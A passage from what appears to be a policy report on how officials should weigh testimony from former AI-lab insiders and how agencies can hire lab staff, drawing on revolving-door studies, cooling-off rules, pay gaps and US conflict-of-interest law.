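He has generally predicted the technology's direction well but its timing less reliably. His team did much of the grading, so an independent score would be more convincing. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so his 2028 estimate alone cannot show whether he is a good forecaster. Senators would learn more from a dozen dated predictions about the next 12 months.

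### Common sources of error

People who leave a developer and speak out are likely to be more worried than those who stay, whose salaries, shares and friends there make it easier to feel comfortable. Interviewing both groups, along with some people who left for unrelated reasons such as a move to another city, can correct for this bias. Marks's remark that concern increases with seniority suggests that Coxon was not an outlier at Anthropic, although Marks is worried himself.

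A grievance can make a former insider remember selectively. This matters less if she said the same thing before the quarrel, so an investigator should look for old emails, performance reviews and messages to friends. The company will also find it hard to call her unreliable if it praised her judgement a few months earlier.

Owning shares can bias a witness for or against a company. Coxon has none in Anthropic but told Axios that he still holds equity in OpenAI, its main rival. Someone in that position might gain from damaging Anthropic alone, but Coxon criticised both companies, which counts in his favour. A statement generally deserves more trust if being believed would cost the speaker money than if it would make him money, and every witness should have to disclose what they own.

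Funding from campaign groups or their donors can affect who has time to testify and make separate sources less independent than they look. Coefficient Giving, which distributes Moskovitz and Tuna's money, awarded Redwood Research about $36.6 million for work on controlling AI, according to The Next Web. Redwood then helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The funding does not make the findings wrong, since they rest on transcripts that somebody else could read. But an official who weighs Redwood's findings alongside the account of a former insider with the same donor should at least know about the connection.

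A former insider's knowledge of one team is easy to mistake for knowledge of the whole company. Someone who says "Nobody tested for that" often knows only that nobody on their own team did. An organisation chart from the month in question helps the investigator see who else to ask. If the insider's knowledge is out of date, the investigator can ask the same question of someone who left more recently.

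### What a financial sacrifice proves

Coxon's supporters can reply that he gave up shares in a company heading for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, whereas people who invent a story normally expect to gain by it. The same argument applies to Kokotajlo, who was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. It is a good argument, because a large and certain loss makes it much less likely that someone is lying.

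Financial sacrifice makes a former insider only slightly less likely to be wrong, since people who put their savings into a failing company are also sincere. Sacrifice is therefore good support for a statement such as "I heard executives say they were afraid", where the main worry is dishonesty, but poor support for a prediction, where the main worry is error. It may even make mistakes harder to correct, because someone who has given up a fortune for a belief will be reluctant to abandon it. Officials also need to consider what a witness gained. A reputation, an audience and a new career in advocacy can matter a lot to someone who wants them, even if they are worth less than the lost shares.

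### How much agreement is worth

When several people say the same thing, its credibility depends on how each of them knows. For illustration, suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company hid a failed safety test, which gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Three former employees then say that it did. If each of them would be four times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false, each statement multiplies the odds by 4.

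If the three witnesses learned of it independently, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 16 to 1 in favour, which is a probability of about 94 per cent. If all three are repeating what one colleague told them, their accounts count as only one piece of evidence, so the odds become 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the probability is 50 per cent. Most real cases lie between these two. If the second and third witnesses share most of their information with the first, and each multiplies the odds by only 1.5, the probability is about 69 per cent.

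The investigator can rarely know that the right multiplier is 4 rather than 3 or 6. But the gap between 94 and 50 depends entirely on who told the witnesses, which they can answer, so it is worth asking them before counting how many there are.

Whether a claim is firsthand matters most for open letters. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. If such a letter says that its signatories are worried, each signature is separate evidence of one person's worry, so 1,300 signatures carry substantial weight. But if it says that a company skipped a test, most of the signatories are probably relying on the word of the colleague who wrote it. This problem hardly arises with the 2024 letter on the right to warn, which mainly asked for new rules.

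An investigator who wants to use a letter as evidence should contact the signatories separately and ask which sentences they know to be true from their own work. Confirmation from three people who witnessed the events is stronger evidence than 300 signatures from people who did not. Asking people why they declined to sign also helps, since some may have had a factual objection.

### What counts as a rebuttal

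A company's reply rebuts an insider's account only if it identifies which statement is wrong and says what happened instead. It has to concern the same model and dates, and come from somebody who was in a position to know. It should also cite a record that outsiders can inspect. After Coxon's resignation, Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. That could be true without contradicting anything Coxon wrote, though Coxon's statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" contained nothing specific for Anthropic to deny.

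Investigators want specific denials, but even a specific denial needs evidence. When Kokotajlo went public in 2024 about the Bing tests in India, a Microsoft spokesman replied that the tests had not used OpenAI's models. The company later confirmed that some of them had used an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed them first. The spokesman may well have believed what he said. Asking for the test records would have caught the mistake sooner than debating Kokotajlo's reliability.

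Companies sometimes answer a narrower question than the one at issue. "We have no record of an approved release" does not rule out an unapproved one, and "we are not aware of any harm" may mean that nobody looked. The investigator should put the witness's original statement to the company again, word for word, and ask whether it is true. If privacy law or a pending lawsuit prevents a public answer, the company can usually still give the details to a regulator in confidence. If it refuses to do even that, the witness's account remains unanswered, though the refusal is not an admission.

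### When the evidence is confidential

Sometimes the public cannot see the document that would settle a dispute. The best solution is for someone both sides accept to read it and report what it shows. That person should say what they saw, what they asked for and did not get, and who could edit their report. METR's reviews of Anthropic are useful partly because METR discloses when the company withheld something important.

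If nobody outside the company can read a document that a former employee describes, the investigator can still ask the company to confirm its date, author, recipients and subject. These details reveal few secrets. If she described all four correctly, her account of the contents is more believable too, unless she could have learned those details from a calendar invitation or a colleague's gossip. When asking the company about the contents, the investigator should leave out anything that would identify her, which may mean waiting until more than one person could have been the source.

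Anyone who writes up confidential evidence needs to keep it separate from their own opinion of it. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their judgements and to explain how uncertain they are. An agency could adopt the same practice. A minister or senator reading a one-page summary should be able to tell whether the agency has read an email itself or been told about it by a source it considers reliable.

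A claim that nobody can yet check should stay on file as unverified, with a note of what would confirm it. Officials can meanwhile take steps that make sense whether or not the claim is true. For example, they can order the company to preserve its records, which does little harm if the former employee is mistaken. They should not fine the company or accuse it publicly until somebody has seen evidence that confirms the claim.

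## What studies of the revolving door found

An agency that hires a former insider cannot check all her work as an investigator can check a witness's account, statement by statement, because she will make hundreds of small judgements and her colleagues will review only some of them. Her old employer might influence those judgements, and so might the employer she hopes to join next. Since the 1970s researchers have looked for both kinds of influence among patent examiners, securities lawyers, bank supervisors, credit analysts and nursing-home inspectors. They have learned much more about people who leave for industry than about people who come from it, but a testing institute that recruits from a frontier developer needs to know about the second group.

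### Four explanations and what they predict

Officials may go easy on a company they hope will hire them. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) describes the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force procurement official who approved a Boeing contract at inflated prices to improve her chances of a job there and was sentenced to nine months in prison. Few cases are this clear, because an official can be lenient without making a deal with the company.

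The prospect of a job can also make officials stricter. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator wants lawyers who can win such cases, and it can see which of the regulator's lawyers are good at it. According to *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), it is not obvious in theory whether hoping for a bank job should make credit analysts more or less accurate.

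People who have worked in an industry may keep seeing issues from its perspective, whether or not they want to return to it. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (2014) calls this "epistemic capture."

But an official with the same background also knows things her colleagues don't. A researcher who has trained a model to do well on a safety benchmark will probably be quicker to notice when another company has done so. Her old employer also loses her help in dealing with the government, so the government can weaken the company's influence by hiring her.

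| Explanation | Direction | What a study should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Officials favour future employers | Exit | Leniency towards likely employers, especially when they are hiring or the official is about to leave |
| Officials show skill or toughness | Exit | The people industry hires did stricter or more accurate work than those who stayed |
| Recruits sympathise with their old industry | Entry | Recruits from industry are more lenient than other staff |
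| Recruits bring expertise | Entry | Recruits from industry catch more problems or win more cases |

One official can feel several of these pressures at once, so when a study finds no average difference between two groups of officials, two effects may have cancelled each other out.

### Leniency towards future employers

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide which applications become patents. Inventors usually apply through law firms, and these firms also hire many former examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who handled them and to those examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted between 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower figure adjusts for each examiner's general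 leniency and each firm's usual success.

Tabakovic and Wollmann give several reasons to doubt that this gap arose innocently, with examiners admiring a firm's applications, approving more of them and then wanting to work there. The office allocates applications within each speciality more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked. Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but had offices near the one that did, granting 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to firms in the same postal district. The gap was larger in years when firms were hiring a lot.

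Patent examiners who leave government tend to find jobs near where they studied. One test found that these examiners, while still in government, were more generous to firms near their old universities. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern. Favouring likely employers can explain this result, but the quality of the firms' applications cannot, because the examiners had all chosen their universities before they examined any patents.

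Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker inventions.

Most of the examiners who left were junior and had spent only a few years in the job. After about two years an examiner earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, while a patent attorney could start on as much as $160,000. A supervisor had to approve junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp. The results may therefore apply less to agencies that review junior work properly.

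Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have a similar problem, although they are private businesses. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016), studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but there was no sign that they inflated anyone else's. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' credit. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, at roughly 10 per cent of a standard deviation in the ratings.

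### Toughness and skill

SEC lawyers face much the same temptation as patent examiners. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them later joined private law firms. The study measured how tough the lawyers were by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

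In cases that involved damages, lawyers who left for private firms had won somewhat more than their colleagues, but their other results were about the same. Those who joined firms specialising in SEC defence had been distinctly tougher before they left. Going from the middle of the study's scale of specialisation to three-quarters of the way up was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

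Perhaps the best lawyers were tougher and also got the best offers. The study controlled for whether they had gone to an elite law school and how long they had worked at the SEC, but ability is hard to measure. If ability explains the result, the specialist firms were hiring good lawyers, and the prospect of a job may not have made anyone work harder.

A bigger limitation is that the study covers only cases the SEC decided to bring. The best way for a lawyer to do a future employer a favour could be to quietly drop an investigation. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of dropped investigations by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which would be harder to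 drop, and found nothing unusual, but this is only slightly reassuring.

The data also show that the SEC collected lower damages when the law firms on the other side employed more former SEC lawyers. However, the SEC's lawyers were no less likely to charge the chief executive or refer the case to prosecutors.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 career histories of current and former bank regulators, collected from a professional networking site. It found that more regulators moved to the private sector when their agencies were being strict, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trading leniency for jobs. Research by Agarwal and others, cited in the paper, found that state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings were more likely to leave for private jobs.

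This evidence is weaker than it first appears, and Lucca, Seru and Trebbi call it "admittedly naïve to some extent". Banks need more people who understand the rules when regulators get stricter, so they might hire more regulators even if all of them had been lenient. Logan Emery and Mara Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found a similar pattern across a wider range of agencies. Companies appointed between 10.3 and 28.9 per cent more former regulators after a one-standard-deviation increase in regulation. The companies may have wanted knowledge of the rules or influence over the people enforcing them.

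Lucca and colleagues also point out that showing off expertise can harm the public. A regulator who plans to sell her knowledge of the rules benefits when they are complicated, so she may favour making them more complicated than necessary.

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that financial firms took less risk after hiring a former employee of one of their regulators. This suggests that firms hired at least some of these people to help them comply. But the hires did not necessarily cause the change, because a firm that has already decided to become more careful might also hire a former regulator.

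In *The job rating game*, Kempf (2020) found that investment banks more often hired accurate credit analysts. She studied ratings of securities that banks build out of loans such as mortgages, known as securitised finance. The finding is encouraging because critics had blamed analysts who wanted bank jobs for the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. But analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's, a large rating agency, according to ProMarket.

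### Contacts or knowledge

Companies that hire former officials may be paying for their knowledge or their contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the two by studying Washington lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by an average of 24 per cent when that senator left office. The lobbyists still understood legislation as well as before and had lost only a contact, so clients had been paying for access.

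Seniority seems to affect what a former official can offer an employer. Trevor Incerti's study of Japan, *How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026), uses records of the first job that every former civil servant took after leaving. High-ranking officials from the elite economic ministries were more likely to join profit-making companies, and those companies then received benefits from the government. An agency should therefore worry more about a departing director's contacts than a departing engineer's.

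Most senior officials do not become lobbyists. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of senior US officials under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, identified 692 who did, about 6.5 per cent of those who left. The share who traded on their contacts is probably higher, since people can advise a company privately without registering as lobbyists.

### Do recruits from industry favour it?

Whether former insiders favour their old industry is the most important question for an agency hiring from AI companies, but the evidence is thin. William Gormley (1979) examined votes at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. Commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were somewhat more favourable to it, but political party predicted commissioners' votes better. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites the study as evidence against a pro-industry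 bias at the commission, which seems slightly too strong. Only seven commissioners served at a time, so one or two unusual people could have changed the result in either direction.

Nursing home inspection is a closer comparison to AI testing, because inspectors visit a business and judge whether it meets a standard. Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) found that capture among Australian inspectors took three forms, each of which could occur without the others. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the difficulties homes had in meeting the standards, and some were simply not tough.

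Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to favour less tough enforcement. However, inspectors' past jobs did not predict whether they identified with the industry or sympathised with its problems. Those who did tended to be hoping for a job in the industry later, so even in a study of moves from industry into regulation, much of the capture came from inspectors who wanted to move the other way.

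Makkai and Braithwaite also found that neither captured attitudes nor career histories and plans explained much of the difference in how toughly inspectors enforced the rules. They concluded that capture depends mostly on an inspector's situation, and that banning appointments from industry would be a mistake.

AI agencies should be careful about relying on this conclusion. Nursing-home inspectors had standards to apply, which perhaps kept their sympathies from affecting their work as much. Someone judging whether a model is safe enough to release has far fewer settled standards and must rely more on her own sense of what is normal. If she got that sense from working at a developer, her attitudes could affect her work more than an inspector's did.

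deHaan and colleagues ran a later test of entry at the SEC. For 195 lawyer-cases, each pairing one lawyer with one case, they could find out where the lawyer had worked before. In 141 of these the lawyer had come from a private law firm, and in 54 from somewhere else, such as straight from law school. Lawyers from private firms were neither tougher nor more lenient on any of the three measures, even when their old firms had often defended clients against the SEC.

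With so few cases, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. If lawyers charged the chief executive in about half the cases, the margin of error on the gap between the two groups would be about 16 percentage points either way, before allowing for any other differences between them. The result makes a very large bias unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one that an agency would want to know about.

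The lawyers' backgrounds also differed from those of AI researchers. A defence lawyer works for many clients and is trained to argue either side, so she can change sides without changing her beliefs. A researcher who has spent four years at one developer may have joined because she believed in its plan for making AI safe. In that respect she has more in common with the former nursing-home managers.

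Investors seem to think companies benefit when their former insiders enter government. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) found that companies' share prices rose when the US government announced that people connected with them would take senior posts at the Defense Department. Investors may have expected favours, or they may have thought that an official who understood the company would make better use of its products. The study did not measure how the officials behaved.

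These results weaken the case for recruiting from industry as well as the case against it. The SEC's recruits from law firms did not achieve more than their colleagues, as they should have if industry experience made officials much better at enforcement. The most likely reason is that lawyers can learn securities law in many places, including the SEC itself. Knowledge of how to train a frontier model is much harder to get outside a few companies, so the benefit of recruiting from them could be larger in AI. This is a reasonable guess, but studies of lawyers and nursing homes cannot confirm it.

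### What cooling-off rules achieve

A cooling-off rule limits what officials may do for a period after they leave government. One American rule bars senior officials, for a year, from contacting their former agency on someone else's behalf and from representing or advising foreign entities. They can still take a job with a company the agency regulates, advise it behind the scenes and lobby Congress for it.

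The rule applies only to people whose basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used this to measure how much officials care about their next job. In pay records for 22 million people who worked for the federal government between 2004 and 2021, they found 33 agencies where unusually many employees earned just under the threshold. They estimate that 49 per cent of the regulators in those agencies responded to the rule by giving up about $6,400 each in pay to stay below the threshold.

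Pay scales can produce clusters for reasons unrelated to the rule, but the SEC provides a good check. Its staff were exempt from the rule until 2013, and the cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. Promotion patterns also suggest that the rule played a part. Employees in these clusters had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues earlier in their careers, then accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold.

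After the exemption ended, SEC lawyers who earned more than the threshold had less attractive prospects outside, and they began to take more enforcement action. This suggests that the hope of a private job had been making them more lenient. The paper also found that agencies with clusters issued fewer rules and demanded less paperwork. That comparison is less convincing, because agencies differ in many ways and fewer forms can be a sign of good management.

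Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effects of changing the rule. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. These effects are small, partly because people can avoid the rule by staying under the threshold, and a stricter rule would give them more reason to do so.

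Elisa Wirsching (2025) found that congressional offices and their staff also adjust pay to avoid the earnings cutoffs in Congress's cooling-off rules, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which post-employment limits had little effect on utility regulators and state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff.

Cooling-off rules can also discourage people from entering public service. By March 2025, 39 American states had such rules for politicians, according to a Cato Institute summary of research by Raymond Fisman and colleagues. The research found that after the rules came in, fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures and sitting members were less likely to leave. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn against treating their patent results as an argument for cooling-off periods, because a ban might deter able people from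 becoming examiners, and examiners who hope to leave may work harder before they do.

A ban on contacting old colleagues is a sensible response to the trade in contacts that the lobbying study found, but it does much less to prevent favours that officials do in the hope of a job. A developer that hires a government tester for her technical skill does not need her to contact her old office, so she would lose little from a one-year ban on doing so. Preventing such favours would require a ban on taking the job, which would put off far more recruits.

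### Why studies of similar jobs disagree

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) reviewed research on SEC staff who leave for private practice and called it inconclusive. Studies of the revolving door disagree partly because they address different questions. Kempf found that accurate analysts got bank jobs, while Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that departing analysts inflated ratings. Both findings can be right, because an analyst can rate most securities better than her colleagues do and still overrate the company she is about to join.

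The two findings about the SEC are harder to reconcile, but they can both be true. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed, and found that some of the leavers had been tougher. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that well-paid lawyers became tougher after their outside job prospects got worse. Law firms may hire the SEC's toughest lawyers even though the hope of a job makes each lawyer a little gentler. The design used by Kalmenovitz and colleagues is better for judging what a change in the rules would do, because it tracks how lawyers responded to a change in incentives. A later job is only a rough measure of what someone wanted at the time. *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”* (Hayes, 2015) covers, among other subjects, how to measure incentives and oversight.

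A study that averages over a whole career can also easily miss a few months of leniency. Kempf's exception concerned an analyst's final year. Lucca and colleagues report that Jeffrey Cohen (1986) found something similar at the Federal Communications Commission, where members who later took industry jobs voted more for the industry in their last year. At the SEC, lawyers in their final year were less likely to charge chief executives, but only 15 lawyers had both early and final-year cases to compare, and their results did not differ between the two periods.

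Officials also have more reason to be lenient when the company can see the favour and nobody else can. A patent examiner's name appears on every letter to the law firm, and a slightly generous patent rarely attracts public attention. An SEC lawyer's cases are public, and a weak performance in court would embarrass her in front of the firms she wants to impress. This could explain much of the difference between the patent and SEC results, although no study has compared the two jobs directly.

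Eckstein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the careers of 6,430 directors and executives of the largest American public companies. They found that movement out of government varied with the agency, the official's seniority and the sector, and argue that the rules should vary too. The data only partly support this argument because they cover where people went but not how they behaved in office.

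### Which findings apply to AI

Patent examiners could seek jobs at many law firms, and the gap in grants was visible only because they treated some firms better than others. There are so few frontier developers that nearly every company a skilled government tester examines is a possible employer. Any leniency could extend to all of them, leaving no such gap. Developers do hire from government. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group critical of the practice, lists AI companies that have hired senior officials from the Biden administration.

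There are too few frontier AI companies to repeat the patent study. Suppose an agency passed 65 per cent of models and wanted to detect a bias of 8.5 percentage points, the lower estimate for patent examiners. It would need about 460 decisions on companies likely to hire its staff, and another 460 on other companies, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias. No AI testing body makes nearly that many decisions, so a lack of bias in an agency's statistics would be almost no evidence that its decisions were unbiased.

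Publishing results would probably improve AI testers' incentives more than a long cooling-off period would. When a tester's best work is public, every developer, university and nonprofit can see how good she is. If it stays secret, the company she tested may be the only potential employer that knows what she did, and it also knows whether she was lenient. CAISI's decision to stop publishing its research therefore removed one of the better reasons for its staff to be tough.

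The OpenAI equity that Kokotajlo risked was also worth far more than the sums in these studies. The federal employees in the salary study gave up about $6,400 to keep their options open, and a patent examiner could hope to earn tens of thousands of dollars more at a law firm. The influence of money probably does not grow in proportion to the amount, since some people will not trade their judgement at any price. But the effects in AI could be larger than the modest ones these studies found.

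Equity also matters when people join an agency, because they may still own shares in their old company. Lawyers who leave a law firm do not normally keep a stake in it, so we cannot extend the reassuring result about the SEC's recruits to shareholders. An agency can remove this financial interest by requiring recruits to sell their shares, but it cannot remove sympathy or friendship that way.

Technical knowledge loses its value faster in AI than in banking or patents. A real ban on employment after leaving a job is therefore a heavy burden on the person it covers. A bank supervisor who waits a year still understands most of the rules, while an AI researcher who waits a year may have missed several generations of models. An agency that hires a few experts and keeps them for a decade also has to find ways to refresh what they know. Even in banking, Lucca and colleagues found that the best-educated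 regulators left soonest and that fewer regulators stayed for at least three years over time. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed that long, compared with only 64 per cent of those who started two decades later.

Faster staff turnover would bring in fresher knowledge, but more of the staff would be thinking about their next job. If the nursing-home study is a guide, this should worry an agency more than where its staff worked before. The study also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave over time, so an agency could become more lenient even if each inspector's standards stayed the same.

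These samples mostly follow people making ordinary career moves and include very few who resigned in protest. A former insider who left because she thought her company was reckless is unlikely to feel much sympathy for it. She may instead be biased against it and see bad faith in what was only a mistake. She may also want to please a future employer, such as a safety nonprofit that would welcome a worrying report, so the reasoning behind the patent study applies to her as much as to someone who hopes to work at OpenAI.

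Some critics return to the industry, as Christiano did when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. An agency therefore cannot assume that a critic no longer hopes for an industry job, and would do better to ask her.

A testing institute could learn more about its own staff from a small experiment than from any of these studies. It could give the same test results to two people with different backgrounds, such as a former Anthropic researcher and an academic, and have each write a judgement before seeing the other's. A few dozen pairs would not be enough to detect a subtle bias, but repeated disagreements in the same direction would show managers which judgements to examine. The institute should also record where its staff came from and where they go next, as Eckstein and colleagues recommend for federal agencies.

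## Hiring former lab staff into public agencies and evaluators

An agency that wants to hire a former insider should first write down what she will do. Most of the legal trouble comes from work that affects her old employer, and some useful jobs involve very little such work. Jeffrey Wigand never joined the staff of the Food and Drug Administration, but he helped its investigators work out what to request from tobacco companies. A testing institute could get similar help from a former lab employee in perhaps 20 days a year.

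Testing unreleased models or running a team is a full-time job. The hiring manager for such a post should state which companies the recruit would examine, how recent her knowledge has to be, and whether she would make decisions or only advise. If the advertisement just says "AI safety researcher", the agency's ethics lawyer may not learn about the candidate's conflicts of interest until she has resigned from her old job.

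### Forms of appointment in the United States

A regular federal post, permanent or fixed-term, gives the agency more of a person's time than any other arrangement. It is normally open only to American citizens, which rules out many people who build frontier models. The employee also has to live on the federal salary, because 18 U.S.C. § 209 makes it a crime for a charity or former employer to supplement it.

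*Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), part of the federal ethics rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a special government employee as someone who does temporary work, paid or unpaid, for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. The ban on outside salary top-ups does not apply to these employees, so they can keep another job. Elon Musk had this status in 2025, when he led a federal cost-cutting programme while still owning xAI. The limit allows 26 five-day weeks a year, which is enough for an adviser but too little for someone who has to follow a model through months of training and testing.

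The main exchange scheme, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets universities, other governments and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable by two more. Companies cannot use it. A lab could still give a researcher unpaid leave to take a government job, but she could not test that lab's models at any point in her stay. The Federal Register (2024) describes a similar case, in which a corporation promises to take an accountant back after two years at a bank regulator. That promise counts as an arrangement for future employment, so the accountant has to stay out of any particular matter that would directly affect the corporation's finances.

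| Form | Length | Who pays | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular or fixed-term employee | Open-ended, or a set term | The agency only | Criminal conflict law applies; tax relief on a required sale of shares |
| Special government employee | Up to 130 days in any 365 | The agency or nobody; outside pay allowed | Criminal conflict law applies; no tax relief |
| Exchange from a university or nonprofit | Usually two years, four at most | Either employer, or both | Criminal conflict law applies, including to matters affecting the home employer |
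| Contractor | Set by the contract | The contracting firm | Criminal conflict law does not apply; the contract has to deal with conflicts |

Contractors can run tests and analyse results, but a federal official has to make any decision that belongs to the government.

### The pay gap

In 2026 most federal salaries cannot exceed $197,200, though an agency can ask permission to pay up to about $250,000 for a few critical posts. American developers advertise research jobs at $300,000 to well above that, before equity. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A researcher with that average award who moved to CAISI would earn roughly a tenth of her previous yearly pay.

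CAISI could not match the labs' salaries even if the law allowed it. If benefits cost 30 per cent of salary, its $10 million budget would pay for 39 people at the ordinary salary ceiling and leave nothing for computing.

Former staff who have already made a lot of money from a lab's shares can most easily accept such a pay cut. Those who still hold the shares also have the worst conflicts of interest of any recruits, but those who have sold them don't have this problem. Younger researchers with little vested equity are easier to appoint, though they know less about how a company makes decisions.

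### Hiring in London and Brussels

UK AISI has more freedom over pay than most of the British civil service. *Research Scientist*, a 2025 advertisement for a post at the institute, lists total pay of £145,000 at the top level, made up of £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance" for scarce skills. The institute also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to a pension, about £19,900 a year at this level, but nothing on the allowance. AISI's *Research Director* offers to consider more than £145,000 for that one post and asks for a commitment of at least 12 months.

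For technical roles, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, which gives it an advantage over the US government. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle, because the standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A British researcher who has spent five years in San Francisco might have to wait for a post that requires clearance, though some roles need no vetting.

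The EU AI Office has recruited many of its technology specialists as contract agents, who can normally stay for at most six years. Basic pay for graduates starts at a little over €4,000 a month. People who move to Brussels from abroad usually also get an allowance, and staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax. Contract agents must normally be citizens of a member state, which excludes most Americans and, since Brexit, most British researchers.

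The office can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of every AI provider, so a former insider who still owns a lab's shares would have difficulty qualifying.

### The ban on acting where one has a financial interest

The main American conflict-of-interest rule, section 208 of title 18, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The financial interests of her spouse, her minor children, any organisation she works for and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job also count as hers. An offender faces up to a year in prison, or up to five years if she acted wilfully.

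The matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest, but the amount of money at stake is irrelevant. A "particular matter" can involve more than one company. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a rule that applies only to meat-packing plants is a particular matter, while a safety rule for all employers is not. A testing standard for a handful of frontier developers looks much more like the meat-packing rule, so someone with shares in one of them would probably be barred from helping to write it.

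A CAISI finding that a model is dangerous could cost its maker a lot of money. A lawyer could still argue that some of CAISI's tests fall outside section 208 because companies submit models voluntarily and CAISI cannot block a release, which might make any effect on the value of the shares too speculative. Few employees would want to risk prosecution on that argument.

Small holdings are exempt only if the shares are publicly traded, so even a $100 stake in a private lab does not qualify. An employee can work on a matter if her family's shares in all the companies that are parties to it are worth no more than $15,000 in total. The limit rises to $25,000 when the total includes shares in affected companies that are not parties. For general rules, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all the affected companies combined.

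The $25,000 limit on holdings in companies that are not parties to a matter could cause particular trouble in AI. In the regulations' example, an adviser can review a new cancer drug while owning $20,000 of shares in the company that makes the only similar drug. A tester with $5 million in Anthropic could not rely on that exemption when she examined an OpenAI model, and her agency would have to decide whether bad news for OpenAI would predictably help Anthropic.

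### The one-year and two-year rules

Selling the shares leaves some restrictions in place. Under section 2635.502 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), for a year after leaving a company, a federal employee should stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. Under the same section, employees should use this process for other circumstances that might raise doubts, which could include a close friendship with someone at the company.

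The Code of Federal Regulations (2002) gives the example of a vice president of an electronics company who joins the Federal Aviation Administration. She has cut all her financial ties to the company, but people would probably still question her impartiality because she was one of its officers. A junior researcher from an AI lab generally raises fewer doubts, though probably not when she tests a model her own team built.

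The agency can authorise her to take part anyway if its need for her outweighs the concern. It can consider how sensitive the matter is and whether someone else could do the work, but not her reputation for honesty.

A stricter rule applies if the company gave her an "extraordinary payment" before she joined the government. She must then stay out of matters in which the company is a party for two years from the date she received it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers* (2021). The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) defines such a payment as one worth more than $10,000, which can be an investment. Regular severance pay does not count. A lab that let a researcher's shares vest early as a reward for entering government would probably trigger the rule, unless it did the same for other departing staff under an established programme.

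The two-year rule is narrower than section 208 in one respect. In the 2005 text, an official who has received such a payment from a coal company cannot help decide what the company owes for restoring a mine, but can help draft legislation for the whole coal industry.

### Why private shares are hard to sell

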